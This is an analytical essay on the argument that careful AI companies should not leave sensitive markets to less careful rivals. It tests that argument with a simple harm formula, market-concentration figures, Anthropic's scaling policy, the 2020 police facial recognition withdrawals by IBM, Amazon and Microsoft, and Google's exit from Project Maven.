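# The argument that careful AI companies should not leave sensitive markets to less careful ones

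## The argument and what it assumes

AI companies sell some of their products to customers who can do serious harm with them. Police forces use AI to match faces, armies use it to sift intelligence, and fraudsters use it to copy a stranger's voice. A sensitive market is one in which the product can seriously harm people other than the buyer, and companies sometimes consider leaving one. A common reply, the ceding argument, is that a careful company makes things worse by leaving, because less careful rivals with weaker safeguards will take its place. Safeguards are the technical limits, contract terms, customer checks and monitoring that a vendor uses to reduce harm.

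Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The market here is the frontier, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at the time. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on without strong protections, Anthropic writes, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The example is a forecast. When Anthropic first published the passage in February 2026, it said this situation had not yet arisen, and it rewrote its policy to prepare for it.

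### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Demand persists after the careful company leaves.
2. Rivals can meet that demand, and will.
3. Those rivals are less careful.
4. The company's own safeguards work for as long as it stays.
5. Leaving gains nothing larger, in law or in the norms of the industry, that would make up for the loss.

In the passage, Anthropic asserts that rivals would carry on and that their protections would be weaker. It assumes the rest. Each of these claims, stated or assumed, could be false on its own, and some are more likely to be false than others. For example, continued demand is a safer assumption for an army than for a casual user who cloned a voice because the tool was free and one click away.

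Rivals' willingness to step in is the easiest part to observe. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that hours later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The announcement shows that a rival was willing, but not how much of Anthropic's work it would take over or how soon. Whether OpenAI is less careful than Anthropic is disputed. OpenAI says that it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say that its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

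As for ability, the leading companies are not far apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that a few months often separate the leading US companies and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An older case fits this estimate. Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* puts the launch of ChatGPT about three months later.

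The argument assumes that a company's safeguards will keep working, which is the premise its own managers are least able to judge. Competition puts pressure on careful companies too. Axios describes a general loosening of guardrails as AI companies race one another, and includes Anthropic's policy revision in it. A company may justify entering a market by pointing to its limits, and remain there after those limits are gone.

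### Two conclusions from one argument

Companies draw either a stronger or a milder conclusion from these premises. The stronger one is that they must take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was founded on the idea that by building the technology carefully and drawing others toward its practices, it could make the total risk from AI smaller than it would be without the company. He also grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The milder conclusion is conditional participation, in which a vendor sells into a sensitive market but keeps stated limits on use.

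The other conclusion is "so we will hold back only if everyone must". A safety promise that a company may relax if rivals do not match it is a conditional commitment. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever its rivals did. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the main justification for the change was a collective action problem.

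A company that makes a promise conditional can still act alone. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Mathur reports that in November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without requiring anyone else to do the same.

Of the two conclusions, only "We must take part" requires rivals to be less careful, since otherwise the company's presence protects nobody. "Only if everyone must" can hold even when rivals are exactly as careful. If they pick up every lost sale, a company that withdraws alone loses revenue and changes nothing for the public, which is reason enough for it to want a common rule. The claim is then that leaving is futile, which is weaker than the claim that leaving does harm, and companies seldom say which they mean.

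Companies that call for common rules also attract suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that he sought rules that would suit his own company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their worries. By contrast, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that AI companies had stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If Tegmark is right, the companies helped create the gap in the law that they now give as their reason for not holding back alone.

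### The test in symbols

A little algebra shows how much the argument needs. Let a company supply $q$ units of a product, each with expected harm $h_c$. If it leaves, rivals make up a share $r$ of that supply, the replacement rate, with expected harm $h_r$ per unit. The difference $h_r - h_c$ is the safeguard gap. While the company stays, its sales do harm of $q h_c$. After it leaves, the replacement sales do harm of $q r h_r$. Exit therefore changes total harm by

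$$q(r h_r - h_c),$$

and it raises harm only if $r$ exceeds $h_c/h_r$.

Suppose the careful company sells 100 units that each cause a harm of 1, while each unit from its rivals causes a harm of 1.5. Leaving increases total harm only if rivals replace more than 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the company's supply. If they replace nine tenths, they cause a harm of 135, which is 35 more than the company caused. If they replace half, they cause a harm of 75, which is 25 less. Leaving may therefore be safer even if rivals are certain to step in and cause 50% more harm per unit.

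The wider the safeguard gap, the less replacement the argument needs:

| Rivals' harm per unit (company's = 1) | Replacement rate above which exit raises harm | Change in harm at r = 0.9 | Change in harm at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | −1 | −45 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | +35 | −25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | +170 | +50 |

A company that uses the argument therefore has to make substantial claims about its rivals, itself, or how quickly customers will find another supplier. If the careful company's safeguards wear down until its harm per unit is 1.4, then even at a replacement rate of 0.9, its exit lowers harm by 5 instead of raising it.

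The effect of leaving also depends on the period considered, because rivals seldom replace a company instantly. Suppose the careful company causes harm of 1 per unit, and rivals with a harm of 1.5 per unit need six months to get ready before taking over its 100 units a year. Exit lowers total harm by 25 over the first year but raises it by 25 over two years, with the break-even point at eighteen months. Two people who agree on every fact about a market can therefore disagree about leaving it because one is looking further ahead. A legislature that acts within those eighteen months may also leave the rivals nothing to take over.

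The formula's units and harms per unit make reasonable sense for face searches or cloned voices, but much less for frontier models, where Anthropic worries about a single catastrophe and where one company's presence can change how fast all the others move.

### Law, norms and the use of a voice

The sum so far treats rivals and governments as fixed. To let them respond, add a term $L$ for the harm that exit prevents elsewhere through its effects on law, on industry norms and on the conduct of rivals:

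$$q(r h_r - h_c) - L.$$

$L$ is positive if leaving prompts a law or shames other vendors into better practice, and negative if the company would have done more good by staying and using its influence. It can matter even when it is small relative to the market's total harm. Suppose rivals already sell 900 units at a harm of 1.5 each and take over another 90 when the careful company leaves, bringing total harm to 1,485. The direct effect of exit is +35, which a law that cut harm across the market by about 2.4 per cent would cancel.

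Nobody has a good way of measuring this term. Laws have many causes and arrive years after the events that prompted them, and the people best informed about a company's influence usually work for it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy in 2023, and that the principles behind such policies later informed early law in California, New York and the European Union. That chronology is correct, but it doesn't show how many of those frameworks and laws would have come anyway, since ChatGPT had already drawn legislators' attention to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers a more specific mechanism. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. The steps in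 this account could at least be checked, though so far the only evidence for it is his own word.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer or member can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things from within by complaint, argument or pressure, which he called voice. He wrote mainly about people who buy from firms or belong to organisations, but the terms also apply to a vendor that dislikes what its customer is doing. The argument against ceding markets relies on voice, because a company that stays can refuse particular uses, watch for abuse and argue for better rules. Hirschman also saw that voice carries more weight when the listener believes the speaker might leave. A vendor that announces that its departure would only make things worse therefore weakens its own influence, because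 it has told the customer that it will stay.

Restraint can also make a company's warnings more credible. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 did not prevent a race and, according to TIME, probably cost the company billions of dollars. But many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety first, so they gave Amodei's later warnings to the US Senate more credence. The value of $L$ for that decision should include this added credibility, which has no obvious unit of measurement.

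Staying in a market can also have bad effects on rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that races in order to set a good example leads others to race as well as to copy the example. He considers this a poor trade if the example falls short of what safety requires, as he thinks Anthropic's does. He adds that a company can set norms from second place. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of complaints, which attributes to Anthropic the opposite view, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is more guarded in a footnote to his own essay, where he writes that a company that isn't leading can still influence others to some extent, but less powerfully. That concession matters for the ceding argument because it gives a company the option of staying in a market without leading it.

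### How market concentration enters

Market concentration, meaning how much of a market a few sellers hold, matters to the test in three ways, which do not all favour the same side.

The number of firms able to make the product affects the argument most directly through the replacement rate, $r$. If only two or three firms can make it, losing one may leave customers with a worse product or a long wait, and $r$ falls. In a crowded market, another firm is always ready to take over. The ceding argument is therefore strongest when the departing company is easy to replace, and a company that calls itself technically irreplaceable cannot also claim that its exit would be futile.

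A single dominant customer, such as a defence ministry, can make sellers compete to attach the fewest conditions. It can withdraw its business and damage a vendor's standing with others, as the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic shows. This pressure raises $h_r$, because the replacement wins the contract by attaching fewer conditions. It also raises $h_c$, because the careful company has to loosen its own conditions to stay. How the threshold changes depends on which rises faster.

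Finally, when a company leaves a market, the market usually becomes more concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers. With shares in per cent, it ranges from near zero for a market of very many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four sellers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest leaves and its customers spread over the others in proportion to their size, the shares become 50, 33.3 and 16.7, and the index rises to about 3,889. If all its customers go to the second-largest firm instead, the shares become 70, 20 and 10, and the index rises to 5,400.

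Concentration usually rises when a seller leaves a market, but not always. If one seller has 60 per cent of a market and eight competitors have 5 per cent each, the concentration index is 3,800. If the largest seller leaves and the other eight divide its customers equally, the index falls to 1,250. Where concentration does rise, buyers who would prefer a careful vendor have fewer to choose from, and the remaining firms have more influence when governments write the rules. The replacement rate for a second exit may also be well below that for the first, because fewer sellers are left to step in.

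### How concentrated general-purpose AI is

A few companies account for most sales of general-purpose models, though estimates differ on which ones. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* puts business usage in mid-2025 at 32 per cent for Anthropic, 25 for OpenAI, 20 for Google, 9 for Meta and 1 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those shares give a concentration index of about 2,130, or at most 2,300 if a single firm held the unlisted remainder, which is roughly what four or five sellers of equal size would produce. The figures come from a survey of 150 technical leaders, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025).

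The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed large companies about their spending and found a more lopsided market, with OpenAI alone taking about 56 per cent. That share adds more than 3,100 to the index, so the market is at least as concentrated as one with about three equal sellers. The Decoder reports that the survey covered 100 executives and calls the result an oligopoly. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranked the company it had invested in first. Menlo's survey also measured usage, while a16z's measured spending. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how many serious sellers there are than of how those sellers rank.

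Buyers may also be few, at least when measured by revenue. *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*, a newsletter article from The AI Corner, cites data from the payments company Ramp in which 1 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers bring in 80 per cent of their enterprise revenue. The figure is second-hand and comes from Ramp's own customer base. If it is roughly right, a few large customers could press for looser terms, as a government can.

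Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) measured concentration more broadly in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract business relationships among AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, then computed the index from each company's share of those relationships. On the 10,000-point scale, the index is only about 360 for AI models, equivalent to some 28 equal firms, and about 540 for computing hardware, equivalent to 18. These values are low because a partnership with a start-up counts as much as a contract worth billions, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would show more concentration. The network is still very unequal, with the best-connected tenth of companies holding about 80 per cent of the relationships.

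None of these figures measures the replacement rate. The ceding argument depends on who could sell next month, and market shares only show who sells now, so a firm with 1 per cent of a market may still have a model that meets customers' needs. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released models that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, so a customer who loses a vendor doesn't always need a new one.

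The answer also depends on whether the company supplies models, cloud computing or chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If a model vendor withdraws, its customer can often run another model on the same machines. If the cloud provider or chip supplier withdraws, far fewer firms can replace it, and the competing models may stop running too.

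## Police facial recognition after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew

Police mostly use facial recognition to identify a person in a photograph. The software converts the face to a string of numbers and searches a database for the closest matches, which is called one-to-many search. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that they would withhold this technology from US police, while several smaller rivals publicly said they would keep supplying it. Few cases are as useful for testing the argument that careful companies should not leave sensitive markets to less careful ones.

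### Microsoft asks for a law

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already raised the underlying worry in July 2018, in his blog post *Facial recognition technology*. The post followed a public row over Microsoft's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which Microsoft said covered email and document systems but not facial recognition. Smith argued that if only some companies changed their practices, the problems would remain, because governments could keep buying from the others. He thought it more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government, and he asked Congress to create a bipartisan expert commission.

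By December he wanted laws within a year. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" that would force companies to choose between social responsibility and market success. He proposed minimum legal requirements for all vendors, and companies that met them could keep selling. Vendors would have to explain the limits of their software and let outsiders test it. A qualified person would have to review a match before it led to a decision affecting someone's rights or freedom. Police would need a court order to track a particular person through public places by face, except in an emergency.

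In the meantime Microsoft sold facial recognition selectively. Smith later described a police agency that wanted to scan faces every time its officers pulled anyone over. Microsoft refused because the software would have made more errors for some groups than for others. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, it also declined to install the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated "not free". It agreed to supply an American prison because it judged that the setting was limited and that safety would improve.

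Emails that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit show that Microsoft tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018, the month of Smith's second post. FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition* reports that the agency ran a pilot, but that criticism of the FBI's use of similar technology had kept it from buying the product as of November 2018. Here, public pressure on the customer did more to delay a sale than Microsoft's own caution did.

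### What each company stopped selling

The three announcements came within four days, during the protests after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. They differed a good deal in scope.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would continue to support existing clients. The withdrawal covered only "general purpose" software, and in 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a national biometrics platform, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The platform starts with fingerprints, then adds face matching for immigration officers and finally for law enforcement.

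IBM defended the platform by saying that it searches a database of photographs and cannot take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. A system built for one customer may well fall outside a promise about general-purpose products. But the platform performs one-to-many search, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

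On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image and video analysis service. The moratorium exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules (*We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, which the ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed.

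Amazon's moratorium is narrower than its announcement suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* uses archived copies of Amazon's terms of service to show that the moratorium was limited to "criminal investigations" as far back as 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. The moratorium also covers only the feature that compares one face with another. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would tell FedScoop whether the FBI could use the facial recognition features (*Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and said that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach.

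Microsoft followed on 11 June, when Smith said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". He added that Microsoft was not currently selling it to them. A week later he said no federal law enforcement agency used the product either, but he would not promise to withhold it from them. Wilding found in 2023 that the policy on Microsoft's website prohibits use "by or for state or local police in the US" but does not cover federal agencies.

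Smith made the ceding argument when he announced this refusal. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, quotes him as warning that "if all of the responsible companies in the country cede this market" to firms unwilling to take a stand, the outcome might not serve the national interest or Black Americans. Smith used this warning to argue for a law that would bind the firms that stayed in the market and let Microsoft return, though taken alone it is a reason to keep selling. Microsoft's unilateral refusal was compatible with its argument that unilateral refusal was not enough.

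### How much of the police market the three held

If the three companies supplied most police departments, their departure should have left a large gap for rivals to fill. Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* seems to support that premise, since it says Amazon, Microsoft and Google have "the lion's share of the market". But it gives no figure, and it describes the facial recognition software market in general, not just sales to police. Its three companies also include Google instead of IBM.

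Accounts of the police market suggest that the companies that withdrew were not its main suppliers. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that they were innovators but "not very significant players in the product market" (*Tech companies are still helping police scan your face*). A policy associate at Georgetown Law's privacy centre told The Wall Street Journal that most police contracts go to companies most people have never heard of, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

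The limited evidence on sales fits the second view. Smith said Microsoft had no police sales to give up. The only police client Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid it between $6 and $12 a month, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Hillsboro Signal's *Washington County Sheriff Office routinely uses facial recognition software to scan suspects*. The price is a poor guide to how much the office used the software, because it had loaded 300,000 mug shots and its officers ran more than a thousand searches in a year. Still, sales that small could hardly make up most of the market.

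In the formula $q(r h_r - h_c)$, the quantity $q$ that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft supplied was close to zero, so their exit had almost no direct effect, whatever the replacement rate and however careless the rivals. Police departments kept their access to the technology mostly because they had already been buying it from other companies. Measuring the replacement rate would require tracking what the departments that lost a product bought next. The rate was probably high, but this is inferred from the number of vendors, which Gartner put at more than 80 worldwide in 2019.

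Microsoft did give up future sales. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these algorithms, had ranked Microsoft's software at or near the top in 2018, so the company might have won a good part of the police market if it had tried. The argument that Microsoft ceded something depends on those potential sales, and on whether it would have kept refusing requests like the one for face scans at every traffic stop once it had quarterly targets to meet.

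### The vendors that stayed

Clearview AI, an American start-up focused on police, told CNN that it would keep selling to them, as did Germany's Cognitec, Japan's Ayonix and Australia's iOmniscient. The Japanese electronics company NEC said it was "committed to continuing to partner" with law enforcement. Several executives attributed their larger rivals' withdrawal to politics. Ingelbrecht said the remaining companies stayed because facial recognition was a key or growing part of their business, while for Amazon and Microsoft it was a sideline.

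Ayonix had 60 to 70 police contracts, only some of them in the United States. Clearview had 2,400 active police accounts, though at least some were free trials. Police departments from Texas to Virginia had bought software that ran NEC's algorithms. Some bought it through resellers such as DataWorks Plus of South Carolina, so they might not have dealt with NEC directly.

NEC's best-known American customer is now the federal government. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security named NEC, in an inventory of its AI systems, as the vendor behind Mobile Fortify, the phone app ICE officers use to photograph people and look up their identity and immigration status. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app compares a face with photographs from passports, visas, criminal records and other sources. The databases behind it hold more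 than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Officials say officers have used the app more than 100,000 times, as reported in The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

NEC would probably have supplied ICE's app even if IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stayed in the market, so the app is weak evidence for the argument that cautious companies cede markets to less cautious ones when they leave. Amazon and Microsoft had not promised to stay out of federal work. IBM had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition to all customers, including federal agencies, but its exit probably left NEC little business to take over. The app grew out of technology that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) already used at ports of entry. The Transportation Security Administration,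 part of the same department, said in 2020 that its own trials of face matching used nothing from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft.

Mobile Fortify shows how far a product can get from the company that made it. ICE has no contract with NEC. It receives matches from systems that CBP owns and runs, according to the inventory entry reproduced on DHS AI Explorer. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a privacy document under which state and local officers working under ICE's authority could photograph people in the field and receive either an instruction not to detain them or a code for getting more information from ICE. More than 1,000 local agencies could get the app, which Biometric Update believes to be Mobile Fortify. Any limit that NEC wrote into its terms would then have to be passed from CBP to ICE, and from ICE to the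 local agency, before it reached the officer using the app.

A federal agency can thus give local police the kind of tool that Amazon and Microsoft decline to sell them directly. Under the plan, a patrol officer could also scan a face during a traffic stop, which is close to the use Microsoft turned down before 2020. This contrast is the best evidence in this case of a real difference in safeguards between a company that left and one that stayed, although the two decisions came years apart and involved different customers.

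### Accuracy and conduct

Whether the remaining vendors were less careful depends on what "careful" means, and the best-known evidence is about companies that left. The 2018 Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested whether software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could correctly identify people's gender from photographs of their faces. According to Consumer Reports, IBM's software was wrong for almost 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up by MIT researchers found that Amazon's Rekognition also performed poorly on darker-skinned women.

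Both audits tested gender classification, which means guessing a person's gender from a single image of their face. Police searches require a system to judge whether two photographs show the same person. A system can do one task well and the other badly, although a shortage of dark-skinned women in its training data could make it less accurate at both.

NIST runs the only public accuracy test relevant to police use of facial recognition. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false matches were generally more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, with high rates for African American women. Algorithms varied widely, however. NEC, which stayed in the police market, had some of the most accurate, and NIST found no detectable demographic bias in one of them. Biometric Update confirms in *ICE's facial recognition app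 is new* that NEC has stayed near the top of the identification rankings since. Of the three companies that withdrew, Microsoft had ranked alongside the leaders in 2018, but Amazon and IBM had never submitted an algorithm.

A wrongful arrest can still happen when the algorithm has a good score. In 2020 the ACLU complained about an arrest in Detroit, which it called the first known wrongful arrest in the United States involving facial recognition. The state police had used a system with two algorithms, one of them from NEC. Much depends on how officers handle a match. When the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of mug shots in 2018, the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon answered criticism of this kind by saying that the testers had used the wrong settings, and that police should accept only matches in which the software reports at least 99 per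 cent confidence.

The sheriff's office in Washington County told Gizmodo that it did not use Rekognition in the way Amazon recommended, as Menegus reported in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*. It set no confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, and its officers had also run searches on artists' sketches of suspects.

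Thresholds matter in a large database because even a low rate of false matches can return several innocent people. If a threshold lets through one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of 300,000 mug shots will return three innocent people on average, even if the person in the photograph has never been arrested. A stricter threshold that lets through one in ten million reduces the average to 0.03, or about three innocent people in every hundred searches, but misses more true matches. Amazon published advice on the threshold but let the customer choose it. The ceding argument assumes that a careful company's safeguards work while it stays, but in the one police deployment that Amazon acknowledged, the police did not follow the recommendation that was its main safeguard.

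The vendors differ more in conduct than in accuracy. Clearview built its service on photographs it copied from the internet without asking the people in them. In early 2020, The New York Times reported that the collection held 3 billion images and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to it. Twitter, Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop copying images. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has disputed that European law applies to it. In the United States, it settled a lawsuit with the ACLU in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies, which left police outside Illinois as its most likely customers.

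By this standard Clearview was plainly less careful than Microsoft, but it sold a different product from those Microsoft and Amazon had sold. Amazon's Rekognition searched photographs that customers supplied, such as Washington County's mug shots, while Clearview supplied the photographs as well. A police department that wanted to identify someone with no police record therefore had reason to buy Clearview's service whether or not Amazon still sold Rekognition.

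Other vendors that stayed in the market varied. iOmniscient had sold its technology to police in Hong Kong, and defended the sale by saying it took place before local officers began to act like an arm of the Chinese police. Cognitec told CNN that police should use matches only as leads, and that it had stopped offering software for identifying suspects in the field, although its website still listed it. ICE's Mobile Fortify app does that kind of identification. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), civil society groups objected that ICE treated a match as conclusive proof of a person's immigration status, despite a departmental policy against using a match as the sole basis for enforcement. The department calls the app a lawful tool that supports accurate checks, and officials say that fewer people with legal status end up in detention because of it.

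### What the withdrawals did for the law

Since the three companies supplied so little to police, the case for their exit rests mainly on the term $L$, the harm it prevented by changing laws and norms. The timing makes it hard to give them much credit. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and five places in Massachusetts had already banned their own agencies from using facial recognition before June 2020. Boston joined them later that month, and its police commissioner said he was not interested in the technology until it was completely accurate, a reason unrelated to vendors. Vermont banned police use later in 2020, and Maine restricted it tightly in 2021. Virginia effectively banned local police from using it in 2021 but relaxed the ban a year later.

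In mid-2020, CNN counted at least a dozen bills before Congress involving facial recognition, including one that would have barred federal agencies from using it. No national law followed. In early 2026, Senate Democrats were introducing legislation to keep the technology from ICE and CBP, according to a headline in Biometric Update. Microsoft's condition for returning therefore remains unmet after six years, and Amazon's pause, which was planned for one year, has also lasted six.

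Some campaigners doubted that the companies wanted the right law. Microsoft pointed to a statute that Washington State had passed in March 2020, which requires vendors to allow testing and police to get a warrant except in emergencies. Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police* noted that the state senator who wrote the statute also worked for Microsoft. Advocates thought its protections too weak, and Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU, urged Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that in his view would legitimise and expand police use. For someone who wants a ban, a careful company's influence on the law can make $L$ negative, because a permissive statute that the company backs may pass instead of a prohibition.

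Withdrawal also carried a political risk. The day after Microsoft's announcement, Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, wrote that the government should bar the company from federal contracts. President Trump shared the message with his followers, but Smith dismissed it as a tweet.

The European Union went further than Congress. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. This closely matches Clearview's method, although the Act names no company. The ban stems more from Europe's own privacy law and the cases against Clearview than from anything IBM, Amazon or Microsoft did in June 2020.

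### Axon changes its mind

In June 2019, before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew, Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, announced that it would not put face matching on its cameras. The company's own ethics board had advised that the technology was not yet reliable enough to justify this use, and Axon agreed.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compare the faces of people officers meet with a police list of people flagged as dangerous or wanted for serious offences. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, described the trial as early-stage field research, not a product launch. He said testing outside the United States would help the company strengthen oversight and judge later whether to use the technology at home.

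Axon's reasons concern the technology and how to test it, so the trial is weak evidence that a rival forced the company to act. It does show that the grounds for a refusal can affect how long it lasts. Microsoft made its return conditional on a law that Congress has not passed, and it still does not sell to local police. Axon refused because of concerns about reliability, which improves with nearly every generation of algorithms. Yet the danger Brad Smith described in 2018, that a government could follow anyone anywhere, grows as matching becomes more accurate.

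## Google and Project Maven, Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

The companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020 had little police business to lose, but Google and Microsoft have each stopped supplying something a military was already using. Google left a Pentagon project after its employees protested in 2018. Microsoft cut off part of its service to Israel's Ministry of Defense in 2025, also under pressure from staff. In both cases the customer needed another supplier, so we can ask who took over and how long the change took.

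### What Google stopped doing

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to mark people, vehicles and other objects in the footage for analysts to check. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. The suppliers included Google, Microsoft and some start-ups.

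In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the Project Maven partnership, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then said it would not renew the contract. A week later, on 7 June, it published a set of AI principles, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

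In these principles, Google promised not to build weapons or other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help others injure them. It also promised not to build surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. It remained open to other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

Google's principles did not obviously rule out Maven as it stood in 2018. Software that labels trucks in drone video is not itself a weapon, and whether it directly helps anyone cause injury depends on what officers do with the labels. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did not begin testing Maven for targeting until 2020, so Google left before the project became the kind of system that its principles most clearly excluded.

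### Who did the work afterwards

Google kept working on Maven until its contract ended in 2019, which gave the Pentagon months to prepare. Kraus writes that the Maven team then kept Google's algorithms and had another company maintain them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, but the project continued.

Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* relays a report that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in when Google left. But people usually name Palantir, which makes software for combining data from many sources, as Google's successor. The claim first appeared in December 2019 and relied on one unnamed person, who told Business Insider that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video, according to The Next Web (2019). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, would not confirm it, but said, "If this were true, I'd be very proud," as quoted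 in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company's relationship with government agencies*.

Later accounts confirm that Palantir joined Maven but cast doubt on the idea that it replaced Google. In 2018, Maven's head, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, began working with Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory on a platform to display the project's detections alongside other intelligence. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an officer can now select a target that the AI has detected, compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it, and order the strike from the same screen. Google's algorithms had handled an earlier step, finding objects in the footage, so Palantir might well have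 built the platform even if Google had kept supplying the detections.

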